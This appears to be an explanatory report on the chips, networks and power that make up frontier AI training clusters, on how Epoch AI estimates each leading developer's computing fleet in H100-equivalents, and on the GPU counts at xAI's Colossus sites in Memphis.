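# Hardware composition and utilisation of the GPU clusters that train frontier AI models

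## What is a frontier training cluster made of?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its day. Its developer trains it on a cluster of tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, connected by one fast network and all working on the same model. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, designs one named Trainium.

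A cluster's rated computing power is the peak speed that the manufacturer publishes for each chip, multiplied by the number of chips. No training run uses all of it, because chips stand idle while they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some chips break. The fraction used to train the model is the cluster's utilisation, which engineers usually express as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). Utilisation depends on the memory, the wiring and how the work is divided, as well as on the chips.

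### The chip

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers with thousands of rows and columns. This work is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Chip speed is measured in TFLOP/s (a trillion operations per second) or PFLOP/s (a thousand trillion). The numbers are stored in stacks of memory beside the processor, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read them.

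A chip has a different peak speed for each number format. BF16 uses 16 bits per number and FP8 uses 8. Current chips process FP8 at least twice as fast, but it is less precise. Developers mix formats within one training run. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google's engineers said at the Hot Chips conference that some functions do not work in the even smaller FP4 format, so a training chip has to handle a mixture.

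NVIDIA's headline BF16 figures should be halved for most large training runs because they assume sparse matrices. NVIDIA lists its H100 GPU at 1,979 TFLOP/s in BF16, but adds in a data sheet footnote that the value is half as high without sparsity. The higher figure applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zero, in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. Large training runs normally use full matrices, so the relevant figure is the dense peak of 989 TFLOP/s. For the newer GB300 rack of 72 GPUs, NVIDIA gives 360 PFLOP/s in BF16, which is 5 PFLOP/s per GPU with sparsity and 2.5 without. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* also gives 2.5 PFLOP/s in its per-chip comparison.

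| Chip | Dense BF16 (TFLOP/s) | Dense FP8 (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Maximum power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 700 |
| NVIDIA GB200, per GPU | 2,500 | 5,000 | 186 | 8 | 1,200 |
| NVIDIA GB300, per GPU | 2,500 | 5,000 | 288 | 8 | 1,400 |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 4,614 | 192 | 7.4 | unpublished, perhaps 1,000 |
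| AWS Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 144 | 4.9 | unpublished |

The GB200 row is calculated in the same way from NVIDIA's specifications, and the last two rows from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and AWS's Trainium3 documentation. Power is harder to establish. The 1,200 W is Tom's Hardware's figure for the B200, the type of GPU in a GB200, and the 1,400 W comes from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Google gives no figure per chip, but XPU.pub infers about 1 kW from Google's statement that 9,216 chips need nearly 10 MW.

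NVIDIA uses the name "GB200" for a "superchip" of one ordinary processor (CPU) and two GPUs, but a count of GB200s can mean either superchips or GPUs. A cluster of 1,000 GB200s can therefore have 1,000 or 2,000 GPUs, depending on which is being counted.

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Replacing H100s with H200s leaves a cluster's peak computing power unchanged but makes some jobs run faster. An H100 can perform about 295 BF16 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory (989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second). A program that performs fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle some of the time. The H200's faster memory lowers this threshold to about 206.

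NVIDIA's GB300 has more memory and faster FP4 arithmetic than the GB200. It also uses a sixth more power per GPU, but its peak speed for training in BF16 or FP8 is the same. Trainium3's peak speed is about two thirds of an H100's in BF16 and a quarter higher than an H100's in FP8, so how many NVIDIA chips it is equivalent to depends on the format.

In December 2026, AWS began offering servers with Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to the GB300, with nearly twice the training performance, according to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*. Google announced a training chip, the TPU 8t, in April 2026, but Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026) gives its peak only in FP4 (12.6 PFLOP/s), so the table can't include a comparable row for it. According to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026), Trainium4 should follow in the second half of 2027.

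### From the server to the fleet

An H100 typically sits in a server with seven others. The building block for the GB200 and GB300 is a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Each GB300 GPU draws 1,400 W, so the GPUs in one rack draw about 100 kW. A cluster of 100,000 of these GPUs fills about 1,400 racks and needs 140 MW, not counting the CPUs, network or cooling. AWS groups 64 or 144 Trainium3 chips into a unit it calls an UltraServer. Google's building block is much larger, a "superpod" of 9,600 TPU 8t chips that takes up 300 racks.

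A cluster is a group of racks on one fast network. A site is one data-centre location, which may hold several clusters of different ages with different chips. A fleet is everything a developer owns or rents across all its sites for training, experiments and serving users. The large numbers in company announcements are often fleet numbers. For example, Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that AWS claims the world's largest fleet of NVIDIA GPUs and plans to add two million more over two years. But AWS rents those GPUs to all kinds of customers, and nobody trains one model on all of them.

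Google uses the word "cluster" more broadly than most. Gupta and Mugazambi describe a network that can link over 134,000 TPU 8t chips, and software that can extend a single training cluster to more than a million. Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference* (2026) reports that the first figure is for one data centre and the second for several. Both figures are design limits, not counts of installed chips.

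### Two networks

The GPUs in a cluster communicate over two networks with very different speeds. The faster one is NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection. The GPUs it connects form an NVLink domain, which contains eight GPUs in an H100 server and 72 in a GB200 or GB300 rack. An H100 has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, and a GB300 GPU has 1.8 TB/s. According to NVIDIA's account of training on the GB300, each GPU in the rack can reach any other in a single hop and read that GPU's memory directly.

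Traffic between domains runs over InfiniBand, a network technology from supercomputing, or Ethernet, the standard in ordinary data centres. A GB300 GPU has 800 gigabits per second (100 GB/s) of bandwidth on this network. NVLink's 1.8 TB/s counts both directions, so a GPU can send 900 GB/s to its neighbours in the rack, nine times what it can send to the rest of the cluster.

TPUs are connected differently. Each Ironwood chip links directly to its nearest neighbours in a torus, a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, which can hold up to 9,216 chips. This fast network is therefore far bigger than an NVLink domain, but data for a distant chip has to pass through others on the way. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the longest trip is half of each ring, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Outside the pod, an Ironwood chip has only 100 gigabits per second of bandwidth, an eighth of what a GB300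 GPU gets outside its rack.

### One training step

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What it learns ends up in its parameters, the adjustable numbers in its matrices. Training changes these numbers in a long series of steps, and in synchronous training, the usual method for large models, a step goes like this:

1. In the forward pass, the software deals out a batch of text, often millions of tokens, over the cluster. The chips run their shares through the model layer by layer and obtain a prediction for every next token. The loss is a single number that measures how far the predictions were from the actual text.
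2. In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse and compute the gradient: for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. This takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass.
3. Each copy of the model now has a gradient for its own share of the text only. The chips exchange these over the network and average them, so that all copies have the same gradient for the whole batch.
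4. In the update, every copy shifts its parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The next step starts from the new values.

The chips must exchange and average their gradients to update the parameters before the next forward pass. One slow chip, called a "straggler", or one slow cable therefore delays all the others, which is why mixing fast and slow chips in one run can be a problem. Engineers can overlap much of the exchange with computation. The gradients of the last layers are ready first, so the chips can send them while still computing those of the earlier layers.

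### Dividing the work

Training a frontier model takes more memory than one chip has. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters. A common training recipe needs 16 bytes for each parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages used to update it. At that rate the model would take up 10.7 TB, the memory of 135 H100s or 38 GB300 GPUs, before counting intermediate results. Developers therefore split the work across chips in several ways at once.

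Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a different part of the batch, and the groups communicate only to average their gradients. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across several chips, which have to combine their results within every layer.

Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of the model on different chips and passes small portions of the batch through them in sequence. Some chips are idle while the pipeline fills and empties. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The experts are on different chips, so each token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts and back.

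MoE designs have become the norm at the frontier because they reduce arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. However, MoE models need more communication, because every MoE layer sends tokens to their experts and back in both the forward and backward passes, and the computation cannot continue until they arrive. NVIDIA therefore keeps expert and tensor traffic on NVLink, inside the rack, and uses the slower network for gradients, which are less urgent. A large NVLink domain helps because it can hold more of the model. The 10.7 TB copy in the example fits into the 20 TB of a GB300 rack, but it would take up 17 H100 servers, and much of the expert traffic would have to leave the server.

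NVIDIA has published some evidence of how well the slower network performs. When it enlarged a DeepSeek-V3 training test from 256 to 1,024 GB300 GPUs, the speed per GPU fell by 1.5 per cent with its own Megatron Core software and by 3 per cent with the open frameworks TorchTitan and JAX. That is a good result, but it comes from the vendor, and 1,024 GPUs are only about a hundredth of a large frontier cluster, so it is weak evidence of how the network performs with 100,000 GPUs.

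### Training and inference

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The parameters no longer change, so there are no gradients to average, and each user's request is independent of the others. The operator runs many copies of the model, each on one chip or a small group of chips, and sends each request to a free copy. The copies can be in different cities and use different generations of hardware. If one copy fails, the others keep running, whereas a failed chip in a synchronous training run can halt the whole run until the operators work around it.

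Inference also puts a different load on the chip than training does. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read parameters from memory again for each token, so memory tends to limit speed before arithmetic does. For this reason, Google now builds separate chips for training and inference. Gupta and Mugazambi report that the TPU 8i, for inference, has 288 GB of memory and performs 10.1 PFLOP/s in FP4, while the TPU 8t, for training, has 216 GB and performs 12.6 PFLOP/s. The 8i therefore has two thirds more memory per unit of arithmetic. AWS has gone further with the Trainium3SR, a chip used only to generate tokens. Hardwareluxx describes it as the partner of a regular Trainium3, which reads the user's prompt.

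Some training includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Generating the attempts is inference, and only the learning afterwards needs the synchronous step. Google therefore recommends its inference chip, the TPU 8i, for post-training, the work done on a model after its initial training on text.

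## Which chips do the leading developers use, how many, and how is this known?

AI developers rarely disclose what types of chips they have or how many. Outsiders estimate the numbers from electricity, spending, chip sales and photographs of buildings. Most public estimates come from one research institute, Epoch AI, and their error ranges are too wide to show which developer had the most computing power at the end of 2025.

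Because fleets mix fast and slow chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts each fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of NVIDIA H100s with the same rated computing power. It divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit performance by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU7x has about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit peak, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

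Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the newest estimates that cover all the leading US developers. The estimates were published in September 2026 but are for December 2025. They include every chip available to a developer for research, training or inference, whether in use or idle.

| Developer | Main chips | Owner of the hardware | Million H100e, end of 2025 (90% range) |
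|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | NVIDIA | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and other cloud companies | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Google TPU, some NVIDIA | Google | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | AWS Trainium, Google TPU, NVIDIA | Mainly Amazon and Google | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | NVIDIA, some AMD | Mostly Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | NVIDIA | Mostly SpaceX, its parent company | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

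Only partial figures are available for late 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year, and infers that their computing power will grow about fourfold. That would put OpenAI near 7 million H100e and Anthropic near 5 million. These totals are extrapolated from forecasts made in the spring, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

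### Four different mixes

OpenAI rents almost all of its chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats OpenAI's 2025 fleet as NVIDIA hardware, assuming that its deals for other chips had not yet reached a significant scale. OpenAI's best-known site is in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* put the site's capacity at 1.02 million H100 equivalents in late November 2026, more than half of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

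OpenAI's contracts look quite different from its running fleet. By July 2026 it had contracted for 26 GW, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026): 10 GW of NVIDIA systems, 10 GW of a custom chip from Broadcom and 6 GW of AMD chips. In November it agreed to rent another 457 MW of AMD's MI455X chips for six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). The first of these should be available in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, ServerNews reports in *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*.

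Anthropic also rents, but it uses three chip families. Amazon's Trainium2 probably accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI gives a range of 35 to 70 per cent). About 700,000 of these chips, or 470,000 H100e, were at one Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. By late November 2026 the campus had grown to 818,000 H100e. In May 2026, Anthropic also rented all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre, which has over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e. New Carlisle and Colossus 1 together now provide almost as much computing power as Anthropic's entire fleet did at the end of 2025.

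Google has more AI computing power than any other company, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, gets only part of it. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025 (range 4.3 to 5.9 million). TPUs made up about three quarters of this and NVIDIA GPUs the rest. Google rents many of these chips to customers, including Anthropic, and uses others for search and advertising. A single Google site can hold several generations of chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists four types of TPU at the company's site in Nebraska.

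Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 80 per cent NVIDIA and 20 per cent AMD. It also designs its own chip, the MTIA, but made relatively few of them that year. About half of the running fleet was probably used by Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its frontier models. Most of the rest ran the systems that select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Meta has also contracted to rent capacity from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, but Epoch AI thinks little of it was running by the end of 2025.

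Air Street Press, which belongs to a venture capital firm, thinks the mixes differ so much because developers buy NVIDIA chips for their software and the fastest growth, TPUs and Trainium for lower cost and a secure supply, and custom chips for future bargaining power. This is an investor's interpretation, but some evidence supports the part about cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPU7x costs 44 per cent less per hour to own and run than a GB200 with a similar peak speed. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly 42 per cent of OpenAI's, while its fleet at the end of the year was about 68 per cent as large. Cheaper chips would explain part of that gap, but so would Anthropic's fleet growing mostly towards the end of the year.

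Google also buys NVIDIA GPUs, probably in part because its cloud customers still prefer them. One industry analyst claims that Google also cannot get enough TPUs. Meta has said more publicly about the quantity of its chips than about their brand. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the company's new lab more computing power per researcher than any competitor. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business.

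### From OpenAI's electricity to its chips

OpenAI is the only one of these developers to have published its total power capacity over several years: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chips as follows:

1. Establish what the power figure means. Data-centre companies usually quote IT power, the maximum draw of the computers and network. Epoch AI gives this reading a 90 per cent probability. In the remaining cases the figure includes cooling and other losses, and the true IT power is lower by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.7. After this and smaller corrections, the median for the end of 2025 is 1,950 MW.
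2. Work out how much power OpenAI added each year and assume that it added NVIDIA chips in the same proportions as NVIDIA sold them, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.
3. Divide the power for each chip type by the power that one installed chip needs. An H100 needs 1,275 W including its share of the server. Another 14 per cent for the network and other equipment brings this to 1,453 W. The same calculation for a GB200 GPU gives 2,090 W.
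4. Multiply the number of chips of each type by its H100e value and add up the results.

Epoch AI illustrates the second step with a hypothetical year in which NVIDIA sells a million H100s that need 1,500 W each and a million older A100s that need 1,000 W each. The H100s account for 60 per cent of the total power these chips need. If OpenAI adds 100 MW that year, Epoch AI would assign it 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s, or 40,000 of each chip.

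Epoch AI's model implies that the real fleet has about 1.48 Hopper GPUs (the generation of the H100 and H200) for each Blackwell GPU (the generation of the GB200 and GB300). That combination needs about 4,240 W and provides 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e, so 1,950 MW can power about 680,000 Hoppers and 460,000 Blackwells, or 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model gives a slightly lower median of 1.74 million, partly because it includes some A100s, which compute less per watt.

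The estimate depends heavily on the assumed sales mix. The fleet would have been 1.34 million H100e if all 1,950 MW had powered Hoppers, and 2.36 million if it had all powered Blackwells. OpenAI is a very large customer and rents on multi-year contracts, so it's reasonable to expect its fleet to resemble NVIDIA's sales, but outsiders can't check this.

Spending provides a second estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the rate of spending at the end of the year, divided it by typical prices per GPU-hour and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

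The power figure for Anthropic comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI had an interest in understating Anthropic's capacity, Epoch AI uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It multiplies the median by 865 H100e per megawatt, a figure based on a mix of Trainium2 and more efficient chips, and gets 1.19 million H100e.

Amazon's chip count provides a rough check on the Trainium part of the estimate. Amazon said it had installed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would need about 1.2 GW. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW was Trainium2, Anthropic was using 58 per cent of those chips, which is plausible for Amazon's largest outside customer for the chip. Raising Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power from 20 to 80 per cent lowers the estimate by only 15 per cent.

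### From chip sales to Google and Meta

Google and Meta own most of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates their holdings from chip sales. The *Methodology* for its dataset of chip owners starts with NVIDIA's reported revenue, converts it into numbers of chips using estimated prices, and then divides the chips among buyers. NVIDIA doesn't publish each customer's share, but it has said repeatedly that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated the individual shares. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 9.3 per cent of NVIDIA's total revenue to Meta, which is about 11 per cent of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue.

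Epoch AI then compares these shares with the buyers' reported spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 per cent through 2025, NVIDIA chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024. That seemed wrong for a year in which Meta was expanding its AI work quickly, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 per cent. It assigns every TPU to Google, but this assumption will soon be wrong because Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs to Google, plans to sell some directly to Anthropic and others.

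A sold chip may also spend months in a warehouse or a half-finished building. Sellers book the revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that only assembles servers. CoreWeave said in 2025 that it needed about three months to bring delivered hardware into use, although it later cut this to weeks. Because sales are growing fast, even a short delay affects a large part of the fleet. By Epoch AI's median estimates, 31 per cent of the computing power owned by Google and 26 per cent of that owned by Meta was not yet running at the end of 2025.

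The last and least certain step is estimating how much of Google's running fleet goes to DeepMind. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's computing power for machine learning served Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 57 per cent of the other half and 35 per cent of the cloud half, because many businesses use Google's Gemini models through the cloud. This gives DeepMind 46 per cent (0.5 × 0.57 + 0.5 × 0.35) of the 3.4 million running H100e, or about 1.58 million.

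Epoch AI calls much of this guesswork. Its range for Google's total fleet is only about 15 per cent either side of the median, whereas its range for DeepMind's fleet is 1.0 to 2.5 million. Meta's lab could have between a third and four fifths of the company's fleet. Better sales data would therefore do little to show whether DeepMind had more computing power than OpenAI.

### Permits and satellite images

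A large data centre is hard to hide, so researchers can also measure individual sites. Epoch AI searches news reports, permits and satellite images for buildings with large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, according to its *Methodology* for data centres.

Permits give the first estimate of a site's power. In the United States, an operator normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application lists their number and capacity. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, so the total capacity roughly matches the site's peak power. This is increasingly untrue at the largest AI sites, where the generators may cover much less than the peak. A permit also describes what a company plans to build, which may differ from what it eventually builds.

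Satellite images show what is there. Almost all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so the amount of cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans, estimates each unit's capacity from its size, and calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from sources such as lighting and power supplies. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

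Results this close are unusual. The model's estimates have ranged from 77 to 118 per cent of other reference values, and Epoch AI thinks that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Some initial errors were much larger. The researchers first got 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside, and this makes Anthropic's Trainium chips harder to count.

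The researchers therefore combine sources where they can. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, they had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building including cooling, and settled on 147 MW. For Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, TechSpot reports that they used land-use maps, gas turbine permits and images of cooling equipment to estimate about 691 MW.

Estimating the number of chips from a site's power requires knowing the chip type. If nobody has revealed it, Epoch AI infers it from the site's owner and opening date. For example, it assumes that a Google site which opened in early 2026 contains a mix of TPU v6e and TPU7x. A wrong guess can cause a large error because computing capacity per megawatt varies between chips. The New Carlisle campus, which is full of Trainium chips, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, or 789 H100e per megawatt. Abilene, which is full of recent NVIDIA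 chips, has 824 MW and 1.02 million H100e, or 1,237 H100e per megawatt.

Images also can't show who is using the chips inside. Epoch AI lists DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. Few independent estimates are available for comparison. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it to companies rather than publishing it.

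### How much depends on the unit

A chip's value in H100-equivalents depends on which specification one compares. Epoch AI uses peak 8-bit performance because it believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. A developer that trains in BF16, or whose work depends mainly on memory bandwidth, would get a different total.

The number of H100 equivalents (H100e) in a fleet depends on which chip specification is used for the conversion. For example, a hypothetical 300,000 Trainium3 chips count as 204,000 H100e in BF16, where each is worth 671 ÷ 989 = 0.68 H100s. In FP8, the ratio is 2,517 ÷ 1,979 = 1.27, which gives 382,000 H100e. By memory bandwidth, it is 4.9 ÷ 3.35 = 1.46, which gives 439,000 H100e.

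| Chips in the fleet | H100e by BF16 peak | H100e by FP8 peak | H100e by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 GB200 GPUs | 253,000 | 253,000 | 239,000 |
| 100,000 TPU7x | 233,000 | 233,000 | 221,000 |
| 300,000 Trainium3 | 204,000 | 382,000 | 439,000 |
| Total | 790,000 | 967,000 | 999,000 |

The fleet appears 23 per cent larger when measured in FP8 instead of BF16, and 26 per cent larger when measured by memory bandwidth. Nearly all of the difference comes from Trainium3. The GB200 and TPU7x have almost the same ratio to the H100 in both number formats, so the choice of format hardly affects an all-NVIDIA fleet like OpenAI's in 2025, or Google's newest TPUs. The choice of format will affect Anthropic more as Amazon installs Trainium3.

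An H200 counts as one H100 when measured by arithmetic speed, but as 1.43 when measured by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI says that its conversions are approximate and most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Bandwidth may be the better measure for a fleet used mostly to serve users' requests.

None of these conversions accounts for software or the network between chips. A million H100e spread over twenty sites has the same rating as a million in one cluster, but a developer could not easily use the dispersed chips for one training run.

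### Missing, unbuilt and double-counted chips

*GPU Clusters*, Epoch AI's oldest dataset of this kind, lists individual clusters identified from news articles, press releases and reports on trained models. It covered an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025, and coverage varies by company and type of hardware. That estimate is old for such a fast-moving industry. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper based on the dataset, found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months. The data-centre dataset covered an estimated 46 per cent (range 30 to 79 per cent) of the world's running AI computing power in early December 2026. It probably omits many sites below 100 MW.

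The GPU Clusters table also mixes real clusters with planned ones, and for many of the planned ones Epoch AI guessed the computing power from news reports of their electrical power. One entry, for a rumoured Meta campus, is listed at 20 million H100e, about as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI labels the entry "planned" and "unlikely", but anyone who adds up the column without filtering it will include chips that may never exist.

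News reports create the same problem on a larger scale. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reports that OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, in August 2026. That is five times the capacity of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025, but a lease doesn't mean that any chips have been installed. Air Street Press tries to separate announced, partly installed and running projects. Among the projects with GB200 and GB300 GPUs that it tracked in July 2026, it counted about 100,000 GPUs running, 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million announced, so less than 5 per cent were running.

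That percentage is almost certainly too low. Air Street Press still listed 110,000 GPUs at xAI's Colossus 2 as being installed, but Epoch AI estimates that the first 110,000 were already running by October 2025. Counting them as running would more than double the running total. The index also relies heavily on public disclosures, and companies tend to publicise new projects more than they report finishing old ones.

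One dataset records who owns each chip and another records who uses it, so adding their totals counts rented chips twice. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the Trainium chips in New Carlisle under Amazon, which owns them, while the figures for chip users list them under Anthropic, which uses them. According to Epoch AI, five large technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five developers in the first table used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 per cent of the roughly 16 million then running. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent because they largely describe the same machines.

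Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own websites, and it's debatable whether the computing power used for this should count towards the developers' totals. Epoch AI includes it for Anthropic, which pays for the chips, but not for OpenAI, which did not pay for the chips Microsoft used. Including Microsoft's chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25 per cent, so the gap between the two developers may be larger than the table suggests.

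## What is inside xAI's Colossus, and why do the published counts differ?

Colossus consists of two data-centre sites in and around Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI built to train its Grok models. By mid-2026 the first site, Colossus 1, held about 230,000 GPUs and the second, Colossus 2, probably held at least 440,000. Published counts range from 100,000 to more than 550,000, mostly because they refer to different sites or dates, or because some include planned chips.

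SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and then prepared to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires filing a registration statement. This filing is the best source because investors can sue over false claims in it. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes four batches of chips. The last column below divides the power of each batch by its number of chips.

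| Batch | Chips | Power (MW) | Build time | Watts per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first cluster | about 100,000 H100 | about 130 | 122 days | 1,300 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | about 110,000 GB200 | about 210 | 91 days | 1,910 |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 | 64 days | 2,000 |
| Colossus 2, next phase (planned in June 2026) | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 | not given | about 1,820 |

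SpaceX lists these batches to show how fast it builds, so they aren't a full inventory. The list leaves out all the GPUs that xAI added to Colossus 1 after the first 100,000 H100s, and those additions make up more than half of the GPUs at that site.

### Checking the chips against the power

Power per chip is a useful check on the counts. SpaceX's figure of 1,300 W per H100 is within 2 per cent of Epoch AI's 1,275 W for the chip and its share of the server. For a GB200 GPU, SpaceX's figure is 4 per cent higher than Epoch AI's, which is about 1,830 W without the network. The "compute power" in the filing therefore seems to mean the power the servers draw, excluding cooling and most of the network.

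The same test shows that SpaceX must be counting individual GPUs, not two-GPU superchips. If the 110,000 GB200s were superchips, the first cluster at Colossus 2 would have 220,000 GPUs and only 955 W for each. One of these GPUs can draw 1,200 W by itself, before the CPUs and the rest of the server. The GB300s would have 1,000 W per GPU, but the chip alone can draw up to 1,400 W.

The planned phase has a lower ratio only because both of its numbers are minimums. At 2,000 W each, 220,000 GB300s would need 440 MW, which fits "over 400" MW.

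### What the build times cover

SpaceX compares its build times of 122 and 91 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data centre on empty land. The comparison is somewhat favourable to SpaceX, because xAI put Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory.

Satellite images provide an outside check on the 122-day figure. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the first construction work at the site to 24 April 2024 and the full 100,000 H100s to 2 September, 131 days later, so the 122 days seem to cover nearly the whole conversion.

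The 91 days for Colossus 2 can't cover as much. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), workers were clearing land beside an existing building on 28 February 2025. On 8 September, the gas turbines that power the site still weren't fully connected, and Epoch AI first counts the cluster as running in an image from 19 October. SpaceX must have started counting well after construction began, perhaps when the first servers arrived. SpaceX says the 64 days for the second cluster show how quickly it can expand a facility it has already built.

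### How Colossus 1 grew

The first 100,000 H100s were installed in ordinary eight-GPU servers. According to Lockwood's technical notes on the cluster, there were about 12,500 servers, and Supermicro and Dell each supplied half the racks. A Supermicro rack held eight servers, or 64 GPUs. An Ethernet network connected the servers, and each GPU had its own 400-gigabit network card. This gave each GPU half as much bandwidth for traffic between servers as a GB300 GPU has for traffic between racks.

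At 64 GPUs per rack, 100,000 H100s fill about 1,560 racks. The 110,000 GB200s that xAI later put into Colossus 2 fill about 1,530 racks of 72 but have about 2.8 times the total rated computing power of the H100s.

xAI roughly doubled Colossus 1 during the following winter. By 17 February 2025, Epoch AI counts 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. This split goes back to Musk, who published it on X, his social network. On the February date xAI also reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. In July 2025 came 30,000 GPUs of the GB200 type, again with Musk as the source.

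*xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, SemiAnalysis, September 2025) gave nearly the same mix, with about 200,000 H100s and H200s plus about 30,000 GB200s. The article may not be independent evidence, since Musk had published his figures two months earlier.

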